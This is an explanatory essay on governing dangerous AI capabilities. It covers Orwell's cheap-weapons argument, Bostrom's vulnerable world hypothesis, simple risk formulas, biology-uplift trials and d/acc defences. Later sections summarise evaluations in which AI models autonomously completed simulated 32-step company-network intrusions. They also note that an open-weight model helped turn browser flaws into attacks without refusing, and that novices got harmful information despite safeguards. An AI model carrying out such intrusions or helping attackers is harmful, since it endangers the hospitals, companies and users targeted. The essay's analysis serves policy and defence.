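# Dangerous AI capabilities: protection for everyone, control by a few, and checks on those who hold them

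## The argument and its terms

Some dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) come from abilities that many people can obtain cheaply, and others from abilities that only a few companies or governments have. A petty criminal who breaks into a hospital's computers with a downloaded AI model is using a cheap ability. A government that alone has a model able to break into almost any computer has a scarce one, and is harder to take to court than the criminal.

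A widespread threat is a danger that comes from capabilities many people can obtain cheaply. A concentrated capacity is a dangerous capability that only a few organisations or people can use. One line of argument in AI governance, the study of how societies should steer and restrain AI, gives each its own remedy. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If many people can do a certain kind of harm, some of them will want to, and nobody can list them in advance.
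2. The possible victims are easier to find than the possible attackers, so protection has to go to the victims.
3. If only a few can do the harm, outsiders can name those few, watch them and hold them to account.
4. Protecting and watching both take powers, such as the power to restrict access, to inspect, to delay or to shut down, and somebody has to hold those powers too.

On this view, societies should make the means of protection against widespread threats widely available, scrutinise anyone who holds a capacity concentrated in few hands, and limit the powers they grant for either purpose. One version of wide protection is d/acc, a programme to speed up defensive technologies that do not depend on a central authority. It was proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

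No list of suspects would be complete, because people vary so much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that for almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, a small fraction of humanity would choose it, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. Suppose that one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance. If ten people could do it, there would almost certainly be no such person among them, but if fifty million could, there would be about fifty. There may be no way to identify those fifty beforehand, whereas hospitals and water companies can be identified.

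The claim about the few needs more support, because knowing who holds a dangerous capability is not enough to keep them in check. Everyone knew who owned nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the superpowers still built up some 70,000 warheads. Historians have since found incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war, though how close is disputed. As Bostrom explains, the danger from a handful of powerful actors comes from ordinary motives. A government that fears a first strike, for example, has a reason to strike first. Those who watch the few therefore also have to see what they are doing and have some means of stopping them.

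Protective power is authority that a society grants in order to prevent harm. It can take great effort to enforce. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, enforcing the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Protective power can also become hard to remove after the reason for granting it has passed, which is called entrenchment. One common precaution is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless a legislature renews it.

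### Models, access and holders

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and the level of ability needed to qualify rises quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models could complete only apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023, but in 2025 began to complete tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience.

Developers keep most frontier models closed. The parameters, which are the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves, stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through an interface the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run on suitable hardware and alter. The developer cannot take such a model back after releasing it, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this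 kind of spread irreversible. The developer also cannot ensure that the model's safeguards stay in place, since, as The Decoder points out, nobody controls access.

Restricted access falls between keeping a model in-house and selling it to anyone. The developer offers the model only to approved users, as the AI company Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, or offers others a version with some abilities blocked. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report from November 2026, such limits are meant to give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before similar capabilities become widely available. The head start is the time between approved defenders receiving a capability and attackers obtaining an equivalent one.

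The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to do harm compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. If it takes ten dollars of protection to cancel one dollar of attack, the balance favours the attacker. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as spending. A software company can write a repair once and send it to a million machines for almost nothing, but somebody still has to install it on an old controller in a pumping station. Writers on AI often use the phrase to mean a change in the balance. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains it as the extent to which advances that create new ways to attack also create new ways to defend.

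A holder, finally, is a company, government or person who decides how to use a concentrated capacity and who else gets it. Holders can be hard to identify because "concentrated" has several meanings. An online essay, *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, separates who develops AI, who provides it as a service and who directs it day to day. It suggests that millions of users can share the day-to-day direction even when a handful of firms do all the developing. A reader replied that firms which control development and service can cut everybody else off. The author answered that a firm that depends on its customers' fees cannot easily do that, just as Amazon cannot easily take back the servers it rents out.

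Customers' fees probably do restrain a firm in ordinary times. In a crisis, the firm's power to cut off access matters more, and that power is the better test of who the holder is. When a bank rents a model to search its own software for flaws, the bank is a user and the firm that can end the rental is the holder. A holder would not need any customer's consent for the gravest use open to it, an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes the state with the help of AI systems.

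### Cheap weapons and costly ones

The idea that the price of a weapon helps decide who rules is much older than AI. George Orwell set it out in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, some ten weeks after Hiroshima. He thought the public had neglected the most urgent question about the bomb, which was how hard it is to make. He argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic.

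Orwell argued that the American and French revolutions were possible because almost any country could make a musket. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but it was cheap, easy to smuggle and used little ammunition, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for their independence and sometimes win it. Only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to make an atomic bomb. Orwell therefore expected two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another, to go on ruling the world between them, while everyone else lost the power to revolt.

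The rule leaves out the danger that cheap weapons pose to the people who are supposed to benefit from them. A farmer's rifle threatens the farmer next door as well as the king's soldiers. That omission is perhaps tolerable for rifles, because a single rifleman kills few people and his neighbours can shoot back, but it is not tolerable for a weapon that destroys a city. The essay comes near this point when it recalls an early rumour that some "lonely lunatic" might blow up civilisation from a laboratory. It also ends with the thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have plunged the world into barbarism or might have finished off the police state, but the rule gives no way of telling which.

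Orwell wrote in the essay that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", but only "so long as there is no answer to it". That condition matters more here than the rule itself. The lack of an answer is what makes the weapon attractive to a rebel, but it also endangers anyone whom the rebel, or a murderer with the same weapon, chooses as a target. A weapon's price determines how many people can attack with it, but whether their targets can defend themselves is a separate question.

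*Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) points out that the prediction also doesn't address what happens when one of the super-states collapses. A state can lose control of a scarce weapon even if the weapon hasn't become any cheaper to make.

### Four cases

Price and defence together give four cases.

| Capability | Good defence? | Example | Remedy in the simple argument |
|---|---|---|---|
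| Cheap | Yes | An unskilled attacker uses AI to exploit a software flaw for which a repair already exists | Get the repair to everyone |
| Cheap | No | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery, as Bostrom imagines | None |
| Scarce | Yes | One company's unreleased model finds flaws that software makers could repair if they knew of them | Watch the company |
| Scarce | No | A state's nuclear missiles | Watch the state |

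The argument works best for a cheap attack that has a known defence. Bruce Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, notes that the security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have no new advice about AI-assisted hacking. People must now act on the old advice sooner. The argument is also of some use in both scarce cases, since there is a known party to watch, though watching the state with missiles involves a great deal of difficult diplomacy.

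Giving everyone protection doesn't work against an easily made weapon that has no defence, because there is no protection to give. Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that can be made from materials such as glass and batteries. A government that bans nuclear physics to keep the method secret has to close university departments, and some of the students affected will work out the reason for the ban. Even if things go comparatively well, a government that confiscates the materials needs informers, police raids on private homes, continuous digital monitoring and perhaps summary executions.

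Some people accept that countering a widespread threat requires a new and very large concentration of capability. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online discussion, includes the argument that AI systems with dangerous uses must pass through a central authority before anyone distributes them, and that this authority needs a strategic advantage over everyone else to be sure that nobody is secretly building the weapons. Anyone who accepts this argument has to explain who will oversee the authority, which is harder than usual because, by design, nobody else is strong enough to resist it.

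Biology is the usual candidate for a real technology close to this case. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, so that even a better model in the defender's hands might not help. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* stresses that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, exempted biological threats when he argued that wide distribution of AI would keep bad actors in check. But technologies differ in how hard they are to defend against. Making a pathogen, unlike making the imaginary bomb, takes some materials and services that a government can control without confiscating ordinary household goods. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that their customers would not need their own synthesis machines.

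### The same capability at two dates

The table describes the present, and a capability that is scarce today may be cheap next year. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Let *f*(*i*, *t*) be the performance a developer gets by spending *i* dollars on computing power for training at date *t*. Chips and training methods improve, so *f* rises over time for every budget.

The "access effect" is that reaching a given level of performance costs less over time. Training a system to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys better performance over time.

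Suppose that a dangerous ability appears once performance reaches some level *P*. A company with a large budget *L* attains it at the first date when *f*(*L*, *t*) ≥ *P*, and a group with a small budget *S* attains it later, when *f*(*S*, *t*) ≥ *P*. Between those dates the ability is a concentrated capacity, and from the later date onward it is a widespread threat. Only its price has changed. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, calls this result "Proliferation by Default". A particular model can also go from concentrated capacity to widespread threat overnight, if its developer publishes the parameters or a spy steals them.

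Recent measurements show open-weight models trailing closed models by several months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability.

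The evaluation company Vals set several models to break into simulated company networks. Mediafax reports that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives and a downloadable DeepSeek model 73 per cent. The gap was wider on the harder network, where the model had to go through one company to get into another: the OpenAI model met 27 of the 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. Each attempt cost 17 to 46 dollars with the OpenAI model and two to three dollars with DeepSeek.

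Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test in which another DeepSeek model found 93 per cent of the flaws that the testers had planted in web applications, more than any of the five closed models did. However, the closed models were ordinary commercial ones, and the applications were built for the test.

However, a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder. The tasks included turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, and Kimi K3 helped with such work without refusing. So the ability to find simple flaws already looks "cheap", while the ability to carry out the hardest attacks remains "scarce". These terms are better applied to one ability at one date than to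 a model as a whole.

Some people would rather prevent dangerous AI capabilities from becoming widely available at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would lower the barriers for rogue actors, and it proposes a nonproliferation regime. In Toner's summary, governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure the parameters of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would keep the models from helping attackers.

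Toner objects that such a regime tries to control a fixed level of ability that keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares it to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to monitor anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She would use the time before an ability becomes widely affordable, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build defences, and she accepts limited restrictions that lengthen it. She also admits that very fast progress might leave too little time.

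The objection seems right about permanent restrictions, but it leaves open what to do if the buffer runs out before a defence arrives. It also does not apply to monitoring frontier developers, whose position depends on outspending everyone else. Because of the performance effect, those developers are likely to reach the next dangerous capability while the last one is still spreading.

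## How the risk grows when more people can do harm

A capability becomes more dangerous as it becomes cheaper, even if nobody becomes more malicious, and a short formula shows by how much. Suppose that *n* people have the capability and that each has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Any one of them gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*. If they act independently, all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is therefore:

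1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at one in a million, the formula gives these results:

| People with the capability | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

When the risk is small, it is almost exactly *n* times *p*, so a hundred times as many people means about a hundred times the risk. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that smaller and cheaper AI models will raise *n* by giving many more people access to dangerous capabilities.

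Defences such as vaccines and software repairs stop some attempts. If *s* is the share of attempts that get past them, each person's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from *p* to *sp*, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *sp*)^*n*. Suppose a society will accept a risk of 1 per cent a year. With a thousand people, the risk stays below that limit without any defences. With a million people, *n* times *p* is one, so *s* has to be about 1 per cent, which means defences must stop 99 in every 100 attempts. With ten million people, they must stop 999 in every 1,000. The limit is generous, since a risk of 1 per cent a year comes to 63 per cent over a century.

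### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each person's actions as independent, but attackers copy one another. Bostrom expects that once someone had destroyed a city with an easily made weapon, people everywhere would think of doing the same. The first catastrophe would then raise *p* for everyone else, but the formula doesn't cover later catastrophes.

Attackers may also depend on the same method. Suppose there is an even chance that the method works, giving each person a yearly chance of two in a million, and that otherwise nobody can succeed. The average is still one in a million. With a million people, however, the risk is 43 per cent in one year instead of 63, and 50 per cent over ten years instead of nearly 100. A decade without an attack would be good evidence that the method doesn't work. Multiplying a guess about *p* by a very large *n* can therefore make the risk look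 much more certain than the guess justifies.

*p* also varies between actors. It combines the wish to do harm with the ability to do it, and a government laboratory is far more able than a student in a garage. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) asked whether the many weak actors or the few strong ones pose the greater biological risk. It treated an attack as a chain of steps, with stronger actors more likely to succeed at each. Its abstract reports that the likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits.

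Suppose, for illustration, that ten strong actors and a million weak ones each attempt an attack, and that a strong actor has a 90% chance of completing any given step and a weak one has a 10% chance. If the attack takes ten steps, the strong actors can expect three or four successes in total and the weak ones almost none. If it takes three steps, the strong actors can expect about seven successes and the weak ones about a thousand. An AI system that took over some of the steps would therefore shift much of the danger from the few strong actors to the many weak ones.

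Montague (2023) reads the paper as a warning about the many weak actors, and notes its caveat that the conclusion about who poses the greatest threat might not hold if one step is much harder than the others. A single hard step can keep most people out, no matter how easy the other steps become.

### A civilisation's life expectancy

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) used almost the same formula to model how long a civilisation lasts once many people have the means to end it. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.

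His model has two parameters. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation, and *P* is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The first use ends civilisation. The chance of surviving for *y* years is:

*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

Setting *C*(*y*) to one half and solving for *y* gives the median survival time, which is about 0.7 divided by *E* times *P*.

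Sotos put *E* at about two when he wrote, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he counted scientists who had published on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. In PubMed, a database of medical research, he found about 1.56 million different author names, some 180,000 of them on five or more articles. He thought a few innovations could quickly raise *E* to 10,000. If *P* were then one in ten million, civilisation would have a 1 per cent chance of ending within about ten years and a median survival time of about 700 years. The figures would be the same for a million people with a *P* of one in a billion.

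The count of authors is real data, but *P* is a guess, so the results are no more reliable than that guess. If all 180,000 frequent authors had the means and *P* were one in ten million, the median survival time would be about 39 years. If *P* were one in ten billion, it would be about 39,000 years. The count probably also overstates *E*. Sotos says *E* should include only those who can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, and he accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms than publish on genetic techniques.

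Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It holds *E* constant, but if *E* grew by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years would shrink to about 190. It also gives everyone the same *P*, although a single person who learned the technique in order to end civilisation would be enough to do so.

Sotos argues that defences might not end the danger within those centuries, because biology may allow a great many different attacks, each with its own remedy. If there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years. A society must also detect an attack and then make and distribute the remedy before the disease takes hold.

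The assumption that one attack is enough matters more. Sotos describes a 2013 model by Cooper in which ten billion people each have a yearly chance of one in ten million of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. The mean time to extinction in this model is 8,000 years, even though it starts with about a thousand attacks a year, presumably because each attack also kills half of the potential attackers. Births, at 2 per cent growth a year, would balance the deaths only once the population had fallen to a few hundred thousand.

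### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Sotos advised advanced civilisations to concentrate on defence, and Bostrom considered what they would have to do if defence were not enough. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad.

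The default condition has three features. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to prevent almost all serious crime. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

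He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use a technology with a hidden danger and cause devastation by accident | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong reasons to cause mass destruction | Whichever nuclear power strikes first survives almost unharmed |
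| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Burning fuel warms the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three |

The many-actors formula describes Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability. The more harm a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who can build one small nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive then. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

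Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe. He thinks stopping technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would achieve little against Type 1 risk. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to cause a catastrophe.

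The many-actors formula gives a similar answer. Suppose *n* times *p* could be anything from a thousandth to a thousand, with every factor of ten equally likely. The yearly risk then averages about 54 per cent, and halving *p* lowers it only to about 49 per cent. The drop is small because, over most of that range, the risk is either already tiny or so high that halving the number of attackers would barely reduce it.

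His other two options are preventive policing and stronger global governance, and he concludes that only these could give civilisation a general ability to protect itself. Policing would stop individuals from using such weapons, while global governance would stop states from using them and force any state that refused to police its citizens to do so.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what effective policing might involve. Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive, and officers look into anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output.

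He argues for building some of this in advance because a surveillance system takes years to build, and the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. States could therefore develop the system and leave most of it switched off.

### The dangers of the remedy

Bostrom names serious dangers in his own proposal. Surveillance could help a despotic government survive a rebellion, or help an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life. A world government that adopted a bad ideology could prevent anyone from ever trying an alternative. He calls the unused surveillance system "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes Sanchez's warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and could later fall into the wrong hands.

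He replies that engineers could design the system so that it operates only with the consent of several independent parties and shows officials only what they need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. That would work only if the project stayed careful during a panic.

False alarms are a more practical problem. If one person in a million were planning mass murder, there would be about 8,000 plotters among eight billion people. A system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would flag eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. In his description, most of the people flagged would get a call or a visit instead of a prison sentence. Even so, the system would have to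 be extraordinarily accurate before officers could treat an alarm as a reason for arrest.

Intrusive policing might also increase the number of people who turn violent, since years of searches and suspicion could provoke some who would otherwise have done nothing. *p* would then rise while *s* fell. Even somebody who cares only about the apocalyptic residual therefore has a reason to work against totalitarianism.

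Readers in an online discussion objected that nobody can move the world out of its default condition, so there is little point in debating whether to do so. One reply was that the change would be slow and that many people would contribute to it. That seems right about governance, which states can build up treaty by treaty, but less convincing for a surveillance system that has to cover everyone before it works.

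Others object to the emphasis on lone attackers. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-authored the risk-chain model. They argue that work on AI and biology focuses too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and dangerously neglects threats from states and terrorist groups. Bostrom's types do include states, but his case for watching every citizen depends on Type 1, and therefore on whether mass destruction is becoming easy.

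### How much skill a biological attack still takes

Biological terrorism has so far been very rare and has done little damage. If that is because almost nobody wants to commit it, cheaper technology may not matter much. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this record mostly to technical limits and argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. Some evidence supports this, since, as Bostrom points out, both the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to obtain biological and nuclear weapons. But two examples aren't enough to estimate *p*, and nobody has a good estimate.

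Ability is easier to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

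The participants worked alone and without written procedures on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type widely used in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent).

The group with AI did somewhat better on partial measures. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without AI, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Using results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62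 times.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions.

The trial does not rule out that AI made a difference to the core tasks. So few people in either group finished them that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed, but both groups did much worse. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process, so a real attacker would face further obstacles.

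The participants also used models from mid-2025, and they got access to GPT-5 only in August, about six weeks into the trial. Hong and colleagues say that the results may not be suitable for estimating the worst risk from frontier models. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared yet.

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so more practised users would probably gain more.

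*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, which had found less benefit from AI. Two from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, found no significant benefit. A later trial found that participants did about 1.7 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.5 times as well with Claude Opus 4. The studies differ too much in design to give a reliable trend, but they fit the view that AI's help with planning has grown faster than its help with laboratory work. Laboratory work may be the hard step in the risk chain that keeps most people out.

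### Attacks on computer networks

Breaking into a network takes no manual skill, and here the evidence from 2026 is more worrying. AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control, and estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

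A newer version of Mythos Preview did better within weeks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. AISI also measured how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, for models to complete it four times out of five. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and the newest models were ahead of that trend too.

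These simulations were easier than most real attacks. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, nobody defended the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also did not test whether a beginner could direct such an attack, but a beginner has far fewer steps to get wrong when the model carries out 32 of them by itself.

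Bostrom's Type 1 also includes moderate harms that are so easy to do that they happen many times. An attack on one company's network, which the formula does not count as a catastrophe, is an example. For such harms, the expected number of incidents, *n* times *s* times *p*, is more useful than the chance of at least one. If a million people each had a one in a thousand chance of trying to cripple a hospital's computers in a given year, there would be about a thousand attempts. Defences that stopped 99% of them would still let about ten through.

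Mythos Preview was a restricted model, so its results describe what a few users could do in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on a par with it on a range of hacking benchmarks, and AISI found that GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. This is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos was exceptional, but also a reason to expect *n* to grow, since a second company had a comparable model by May and open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months.

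## How widely available protection works, and where it fails

As a dangerous capability spreads, defences have to stop a larger share of attempts just to keep the risk the same. A central authority could try to do this by watching everyone, as in Bostrom's panopticon. Buterin wants to do it without one. He set out his programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023), when people in the technology industry were arguing over whether to speed AI up or slow it down, and developed it in *d/acc* (2025).

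### What each part of d/acc adds

"Acc" is short for acceleration, which means developing technology faster. "Defensive" means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. "Decentralised" rules out defences that give more power to a central authority. An air filter is both defensive and decentralised, because it protects whoever is in the room without anyone having to approve them first. A national system that reads everyone's messages to catch terrorists might be defensive, but it isn't decentralised.

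Buterin links the two tests by arguing that free and decentralised government does best where defence is easy. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent while it left much of its power to the cantons, and contrasts it with the open Eurasian steppe. Easy defence also gives governments less reason to coerce people. If the internet is secure, they have less need to invade people's privacy to hunt for hackers, and if vaccines arrive quickly, they have less need to pursue people who spread a disease.

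In *d/acc*, he explains what goes wrong when one part is missing. Without acceleration, a society gives up the benefits of new technology, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. He accepts that restraint sometimes works, as it has so far with nuclear weapons, but doesn't think it can work forever. Without decentralisation, central institutions can themselves become the source of the danger. His main example is Covid, for which he cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne, and government-funded research that may have caused the pandemic. The delay is the better example because the origin of the virus is still disputed.

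If the defensive part is missing, many people have powerful tools and nobody is safe from anybody else. Buterin expects this to end in either a catastrophe or somebody who poses as a protector and then stays in power permanently. This is plausible, because people under constant attack will accept protection on almost any terms, and a protector strong enough to stop every attacker is also strong enough to resist removal. The argument also fills a gap in Orwell's rule about cheap weapons, since a weapon that everyone has can still lead to despotism if there is no defence against it. The historical support is thin, though, because Switzerland and the steppe are two hand-picked cases, and mountains have also sheltered many warlords.

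It can also be hard to say which technologies are defensive. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that many nuclear states have described their weapons as defensive, and that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. He finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though that can be hard to answer too. Buterin admits that the boundary is unclear but thinks the principle of favoring defensive technologies still holds, much as people can value freedom while disagreeing about whether taxes reduce it. His argument seems fair for air filters but less convincing for AI systems that find software flaws, because the same system helps both people who want to repair a flaw and people who want to exploit it.

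### How partial defences multiply

Cleaner air and early warnings against disease show d/acc at its best, because defences that are weak separately can stop an epidemic together. Suppose that each infected person infects three others on average. Better ventilation and filters halve transmission, which brings the number down to 1.5. Alerts tell people that they have been exposed, and enough of them stay at home to prevent 40 per cent of the infections that remain:

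3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

An epidemic grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The table shows what happens over ten rounds of infection, starting with 100 cases:

| Defence | People infected by each case | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | About 5.9 million |
| Alerts only | 1.8 | About 36,000 |
| Cleaner air only | 1.5 | About 5,800 |
| Both | 0.9 | About 35 |

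With both defences, the original 100 cases lead to about 1,000 cases in all before the disease disappears. Neither defence has to be very good, and the cleaner air works even if nobody has identified the germ.

Buterin makes a larger estimate in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. He supposes that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate knowledge of infection by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, within his overall range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. But the low end of his range would not stop measles, because a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and after a tenfold cut would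 still infect 1.2 to 1.8.

His factors are guesses, and they apply only where the defences are in place. If only offices and schools get better air, and they account for 40 per cent of infections, halving transmission there prevents 20 per cent of all infections instead of 50. Even with the alerts, the number in the first example falls to 1.44 instead of 0.9, and the epidemic keeps growing. The alerts also depend on people being able to afford to stay at home.

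Measured effects have been smaller than those assumed in these examples. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes. Respiratory infections were about 9 per cent less common with the lamps on, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate analysis of the same trial found a somewhat larger reduction that was statistically significant. Lamps can kill nearly all the microbes in a test chamber, but residents and staff also catch infections in places the lamps don't reach.

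There is some evidence from a whole population that alerts help. Wymant and colleagues (2021) studied the phone app that warned people in England and Wales that they had been near someone with Covid. About 28 per cent of the population used it regularly. They estimated that each extra percentage point of users cut cases by 0.8 per cent by one method and 2.3 per cent by another. Other differences between areas may explain part of the effect, since this was not an experiment, but the study suggests that a cheap alert can help even if most people don't use it.

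Morawska and colleagues (2021) estimated in *A paradigm shift to combat indoor respiratory infection* that protection against airborne disease would add less than 1 per cent to the construction cost of a typical building. However, most of the buildings people will use in the next decade already exist, and refitting them is slower and usually more expensive.

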